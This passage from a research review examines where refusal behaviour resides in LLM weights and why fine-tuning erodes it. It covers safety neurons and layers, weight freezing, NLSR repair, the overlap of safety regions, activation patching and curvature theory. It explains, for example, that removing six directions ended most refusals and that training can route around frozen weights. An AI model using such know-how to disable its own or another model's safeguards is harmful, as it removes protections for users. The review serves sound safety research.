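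How well the repair works depends on how the developer originally aligned the model. With four kinds of preference alignment, NLSR reduced the rate of harmful responses on SST-2 to between 17% and 32%. When the developer had used only supervised training on good answers, the rate fell from 53.3% to 46.6%. Yi and colleagues attribute the higher rate to weaker safety in the neurons themselves. Because the repair transplants from a reference model, it can't add more safety than that model has.

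These results are not direct evidence that the damaged weights caused the lost refusals, because the transplanted weights come from an amplified model and some of the improvement may be new safety rather than restored safety. Yi and colleagues report that a repaired model can be safer than it was before fine-tuning. Their starting model was also lightly aligned compared with a chat model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it is unclear whether the extrapolation would work on a model with much more extensive safety training.

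*Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection to Reduce LLM Fine Tuning Risks* (2025) argues that existing methods, including NLSR, choose what to edit too coarsely and treat safety as a fixed target. Its own method adjusts safety neurons towards safety directions after fine-tuning, also without retraining, and is meant to be repeated as new risks appear.

### Freezing better-chosen weights, or new coordinates

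Two studies from 2026 tried freezing again. In one, Qi, Wu and colleagues still froze individual weights but chose them by a different measure, Expected Safety Impact. Their method, Safety Preserving Adaptation, freezes the weights that score highest and trains only the others. They report that well-aligned models lost no more than 1% of their safety over 1,000 steps of instruction fine-tuning on different tasks.

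This seems to reverse the 2024 result. Better selection may be part of the reason, since Expected Safety Impact is meant to reflect the small shifts that fine-tuning causes. But the 1% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage the same training does to an unprotected model. That damage varied greatly between Guo and colleagues' benign runs. The number of training steps alone does not show how severe a test was.

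Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found that freezing some of the original weights only partly preserves safety. They fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task, then tested it with plain harmful requests and with three methods that disguise or rewrite them. The model's average score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4 with 30%, and 18.4 with 50%. Freezing helped more than it did in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but each further increase improved safety less and left less of the model free to learn.

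Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to freezing weights individually, since safety may depend on combinations of weights. Suppose one row of a matrix has two weights, 3 and 1, and that harmful requests produce the input (1, 1). The row's output is 3 + 1 = 4. If the researcher freezes the first weight and fine-tuning changes the second to −2, the output falls to 1. The output for this input depends only on the sum of the two weights. Freezing the sum would keep the output at 4 and still let the weights change to, say, 5 and −1, which alters how the row responds to other inputs.

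Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for full-sized matrices. The researchers run harmful requests paired with refusals through the model and collect the inputs that reach each matrix W in a table H. They then find the main directions along which these inputs vary:

HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ.

The columns of U are the directions, in order of importance, and Σ holds the amount of variation along each. In the simplest version of the method, the new coordinates are

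W̃ = WU.

Each entry of W̃ describes how strongly one output responds to one of these directions. Multiplying W̃ by the transpose of U gives back the original matrix, so no information is lost. The inputs vary mostly along a few directions, so Kim and colleagues expect safety to be more concentrated in the new coordinates. They score each entry of W̃ by the size of its gradient on the refusal data, freeze the highest-scoring entries in each layer, and train the others on the new task.

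With 10% of the entries frozen, WSR-Tune scored 14.7, compared with 34.0 for freezing the same share of original weights. It was also slightly safer than freezing half of the original weights, while leaving 90% of the entries trainable. In their 2024 study, Wei and colleagues had located safety-related directions as well as weights, but they tested freezing only on the weights because they saw no easy way to freeze a direction. Changing the coordinates makes this possible, although WSR-Tune uses directions in a matrix's inputs and Wei and colleagues had used directions in its outputs.

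## Do the methods find the same region, and why can freezing it fail?

Freezing has protected refusal in some experiments but not in others, and the researchers used different methods to choose what to freeze. If those methods find different regions, that would help explain the conflicting results.

### Four maps of one model family

The published maps for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 look different. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth map to the three already described, based on how much safety training changes each neuron's activity.

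| Study | Unit | Location in Llama-2-7B | Basis of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Neurons | 77% in attention parts; the first 10 layers matter most | Change in a layer's output when the neuron is off |
| Shen Li and colleagues | Layers | Layers 6 to 14 | Gap between harmful and harmless requests, then over-refusal |
| Wei and colleagues | Weights | Safety and utility overlap least in feed-forward parts | Effect on the probability of refusals |
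| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Many layers, mostly late ones | Change in activity after safety training |

Differences in definition explain much of this. Zhao and colleagues counted safety neurons, Wei and colleagues measured overlap with utility, and Chen and colleagues searched only the feed-forward parts. Zhao and colleagues switched neurons off from the first layer onwards. Because damage to an early layer affects the input of every later one, this test tends to make early layers look essential. Their first 10 layers also include half of the range that Shen Li and colleagues identified.

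The fourth map may highlight late layers for a similar reason. If safety training changes an early layer, the difference carries forward, so neurons near the end of the network can show large changes that began earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma-7B the neurons that changed most were in relatively early layers.

Definitions cannot explain why a single method would find different regions in the same model when only the prompts change.

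### Ten sets of prompts

Li and colleagues ran each method on its original identification dataset and on nine others of the same size, which they drew from a public collection of harmful questions. They then measured the overlap among each method's ten regions with intersection over union (IoU), the number of items in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one.

If two methods each pick 5% of a model's weights at random, they will share 0.25% of the weights (5% of 5%) and together cover 9.75%, so their IoU is 0.25 / 9.75, or about 0.026. For ten random regions, the IoU is practically zero. When Li and colleagues took the top 5% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU of the ten regions was 0.36 with SNIP scores and 0.66 with Wanda scores. The methods clearly detect something real, but the prompts influence which weights they select.

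| Method | IoU of ten regions | IoU after removing utility regions |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP (weights) | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda (weights) | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues' neurons | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR (LoRA weights) | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models each and, for SNIP and Wanda, several region sizes. These figures understate how much the regions overlap, because adding a dataset can never shrink the union or enlarge the intersection. If all ten regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.36 means that between 38% and 85% of each region is common to all ten, depending on how the remaining weights are distributed. The regions could therefore still share a substantial stable core.

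The lowest figure, 0.01, is for NLSR on Mistral-7B. NLSR's figures on the other two models were 0.39 and 0.45. NLSR trains a new set of LoRA weights for each dataset, and different pairs of LoRA matrices can produce the same change in the model, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from which pair of matrices training produced.

The right-hand column is stronger evidence against the idea of a safety region. Li and colleagues found the components most important for harmless requests and subtracted them from all ten safety regions, which lowered the IoU for Zhao and colleagues' neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.62 to 0.16. This subtraction can lower the IoU only if the removed components make up a larger share of the regions' intersection than of their union. The regions found with different prompts had overlapped mainly on neurons that the model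 also uses for ordinary requests.

Agreement also depends on how similar the prompts are. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. When the researchers started with the other dataset and added these nine one by one, the overlap of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's utility-free neurons seemed to stabilize, and the last addition lowered it by only 3.3%. When they started with the nine instead, adding the other dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. They also tested datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to give more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlations were weak for Zhao and colleagues' neurons, at 0.12 to 0.28.

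Zhao and colleagues found little overlap between the safety neurons for different languages, whereas *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a very small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages. Both findings can be true, because languages may share only a few safety neurons, and those few may matter a great deal.

### What survived of the safety layers

Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first of the two stages in the method for finding safety layers. That stage identifies layers where the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests diverge. In all four models and with all ten datasets, the representations began to diverge at about the same depth as in the original study.

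The second stage sets exact boundaries by scaling layers and counting over-refusals. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so the researchers counted them with keyword lists and with GPT-4, whose judgements closely matched a human's. Neither count matched the published number for the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat. The boundaries also changed with the prompts. In that model, refusals peaked when the scaled range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, rather than the published 14.

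There is good evidence that these models begin to distinguish harmful requests in their middle layers, but little evidence for a block of safety layers with clear boundaries.

Li and colleagues caution that their results concern the consistency of the methods and do not invalidate the effects measured in earlier studies. Removing either of two different sets of weights can end refusal. They measured only the overlap and did not ablate the common core on its own, which would have tested whether the stable part of the region is also the part that refusal depends on.

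### Copying activity from a safer model

Chen and colleagues avoided ablation altogether. They trained pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then gave them safety training based on pairs of better and worse answers. This produced two versions of each model, before and after safety training. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given token. Each neuron's score was the typical size of the difference between its activations in the two versions, on the same text:

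change score = √(average over tokens of (activation before − activation after)²).

The researchers tested the highest-scoring neurons with activation patching. They copied these neurons' activations from the safer version of the model into the less safe one as it generated text. For each new token, they ran both versions on the text so far, replaced the chosen activations in the less safe version, and used that version to generate the token.

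Patching 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons, was enough to make the less safe version behave much like the safer one. A model trained to score harmfulness rated the responses, with lower scores meaning safer. On BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions, patching lowered Llama-2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, close to the safety-trained version's −11.8. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

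Chen and colleagues report that patching the safety neurons recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. The NeurIPS 2025 version of their study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also reports that these neurons make up about 5% of the model's neurons. Recovery was less complete on harder tests such as HarmBench, where patching restored between 71% and 82% of the improvement from safety training.

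The sets of neurons also overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs with different random seeds. This is compatible with the low overlaps in the ten-dataset study, because these runs used the same training data and prompts and differed only in their seeds.

Patching shows that a small set of neurons can carry the information that makes a model refuse, but not that those neurons compute it. The copied activations already reflect everything the safer model computed in its earlier layers. This dependence on earlier layers also means that freezing the neurons' weights would not hold their activations constant, since fine-tuning could still change their inputs.

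### Does safety have directions of its own?

A region could also consist of directions, each a particular combination of changes to many weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference. They repeated the analysis with models they had trained only to give safe answers.

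Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful questions and answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the main alignment directions. These directions contained about the same share of both changes, whereas directions specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful one. Changes along them affected both mathematical skill and harmfulness more than changes of equal size along random directions did. They conclude that the model is generally sensitive to changes in these directions.

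Another experiment mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% harmful examples. Filtering the main alignment directions out of the resulting weight change reduced mathematical accuracy faster than filtering out random directions, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

The published figures are less clear-cut for Qwen-2.5-7B, the largest Qwen model. Training on the mixed data raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. With only the top quarter of the alignment directions kept, accuracy was 75% and harmfulness was 1.56. With a random quarter kept, accuracy was also 75%, but harmfulness was about 1.40. The paper's text attributes these figures to removing directions, but the table's caption and trend fit keeping them. The alignment directions seem to account for somewhat more of the rise in harmfulness than of the gain in mathematics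 accuracy, although the difference is small.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the changes. In the aligned models, harmful fine-tuning most resembled mathematical fine-tuning, not a reversal of alignment. Similarly, the internal activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for mathematics prompts.

This is strong evidence against a safety region made of the largest directions of change, but weaker evidence against a small one. Wei and colleagues had ended most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals by removing six directions, after sparing those that mattered for utility. A comparison of the largest directions could easily miss six small ones. The activation result has a similar limit, because harmful and harmless prompts can vary along the same main directions and still differ consistently along a minor one. Such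 a difference would fit the reproducible gap in the middle layers.

### Training around the frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around frozen weights. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility, which they call functional compensation, in which other neurons take over the work of the frozen ones.

Suppose the frozen weights detect a harmful request and produce a signal of 2, a later weight multiplies it by 3, and the model refuses when the result is above 4. Here the result is 6, so it refuses. Fine-tuning can make the model answer without changing the frozen weights or their signal. It can lower the later weight to 1, which gives 2, or leave that weight alone and add −3 from another neuron, which gives 3.

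A simpler explanation is that identification is unstable, so a freeze based on one set of prompts may miss weights that matter for others. This is unlikely to explain Wei and colleagues' result, because even freezing the top two-thirds of the weights gave little protection. A freeze that large should include most of the weights that any other set of prompts would identify.

The new-routes explanation fits that result well, but it remains a conjecture because none of these studies traced a new route through a fine-tuned model. Researchers could test it by returning the unfrozen weights to their original values one group at a time and checking which group brings refusal back.

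### Weights that serve both safety and ability

If refusal and ordinary skills depend on the same weights, training those weights on a new task can disturb refusal, but freezing them makes the task harder to learn.

There is considerable evidence that safety and helpfulness share neurons. About 15,000 of the 20,000 safety neurons that Chen and colleagues found in each model were also among the top neurons for helpfulness, which they identified in the same way. Safety training and helpfulness training needed different activations from these shared neurons. When the researchers copied the neurons' activations from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety, the second model became more helpful and less safe in all three model families. Copying activations from the safety-trained model into the helpfulness-trained one made it safer and less helpful.

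Because safety shares weights with general ability, protecting only the weights exclusive to safety might fail. This sharing also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal survived mathematics training better when they had built it into neurons that general ability does not need. Wei and colleagues froze a large set of weights chosen for their importance to refusal, which must have included many shared ones. Freezing shared weights should have made it harder for the model to learn, but sharing does not explain why refusal still disappeared.

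### Curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a related puzzle. A model has billions of weights, so if only a few directions matter for safety, an unrelated task should push the weights almost perpendicular to them. Yet harmless fine-tuning can damage safety. They argue that training may start out perpendicular but then curves towards the sensitive directions. Their theory has three conditions:

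- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. The Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights, has a few large values and many near zero.
- The gradient of the new task, g, has almost no component along those directions at the start.
- The gradient changes during training in a way that gives it such a component. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss, Hg must point partly along the sensitive directions. Its strength there, weighted by F, is γ.

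After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g.

The first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions, so movement along them grows with t², where t is training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Let the new task's loss be x + xy, let safety depend only on y, and start both weights at zero. The gradient is (1 + y, x), which is (1, 0) at the start, so training at first moves only x. After a short training time t, x has fallen to about −t. The gradient for y is then also about −t, and y has risen to about t²/2. If we measure the loss of safety as y²/2, it is about t⁴/8.

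Springer and colleagues prove that movement along the sensitive directions reduces safety, and that under the three conditions this movement grows at least as fast as t², apart from smaller correction terms. However, their bound on the loss of safety contains an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The fourth-power law may still hold, but the proof as written does not establish it for early training, the period the law is meant to describe.

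Their experiments cover less than the theory. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, they estimated F from 100 safe answers and found a few large values, as the first condition requires. However, if each answer contributed one gradient, the estimate could have had at most 100 non-zero values out of 4,096, whatever the model. They also calculated how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was generally larger for datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. They did not measure γ, which would have taken too much computation, or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

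Training did not always cause damage in their own results either. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems barely changed Llama's harmfulness score, which went from 1.11 to 1.10 on a five-point scale, but the same kind of training raised Qwen's from 1.24 to 3.63.

The theory alone doesn't explain why freezing fails, since freezing y in the two-weight example would prevent the damage completely. In a real model, a sensitive direction usually combines many weights, so fine-tuning can still move the model along it when only some of those weights are frozen. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that freezing combinations of weights protected refusal better than freezing the same share of individual weights. Springer and colleagues add that the sensitive directions may rotate during training, so that a freeze chosen at the start gradually protects the wrong ones. They give a mathematical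 bound on how fast this can happen, but did not measure it in a model.
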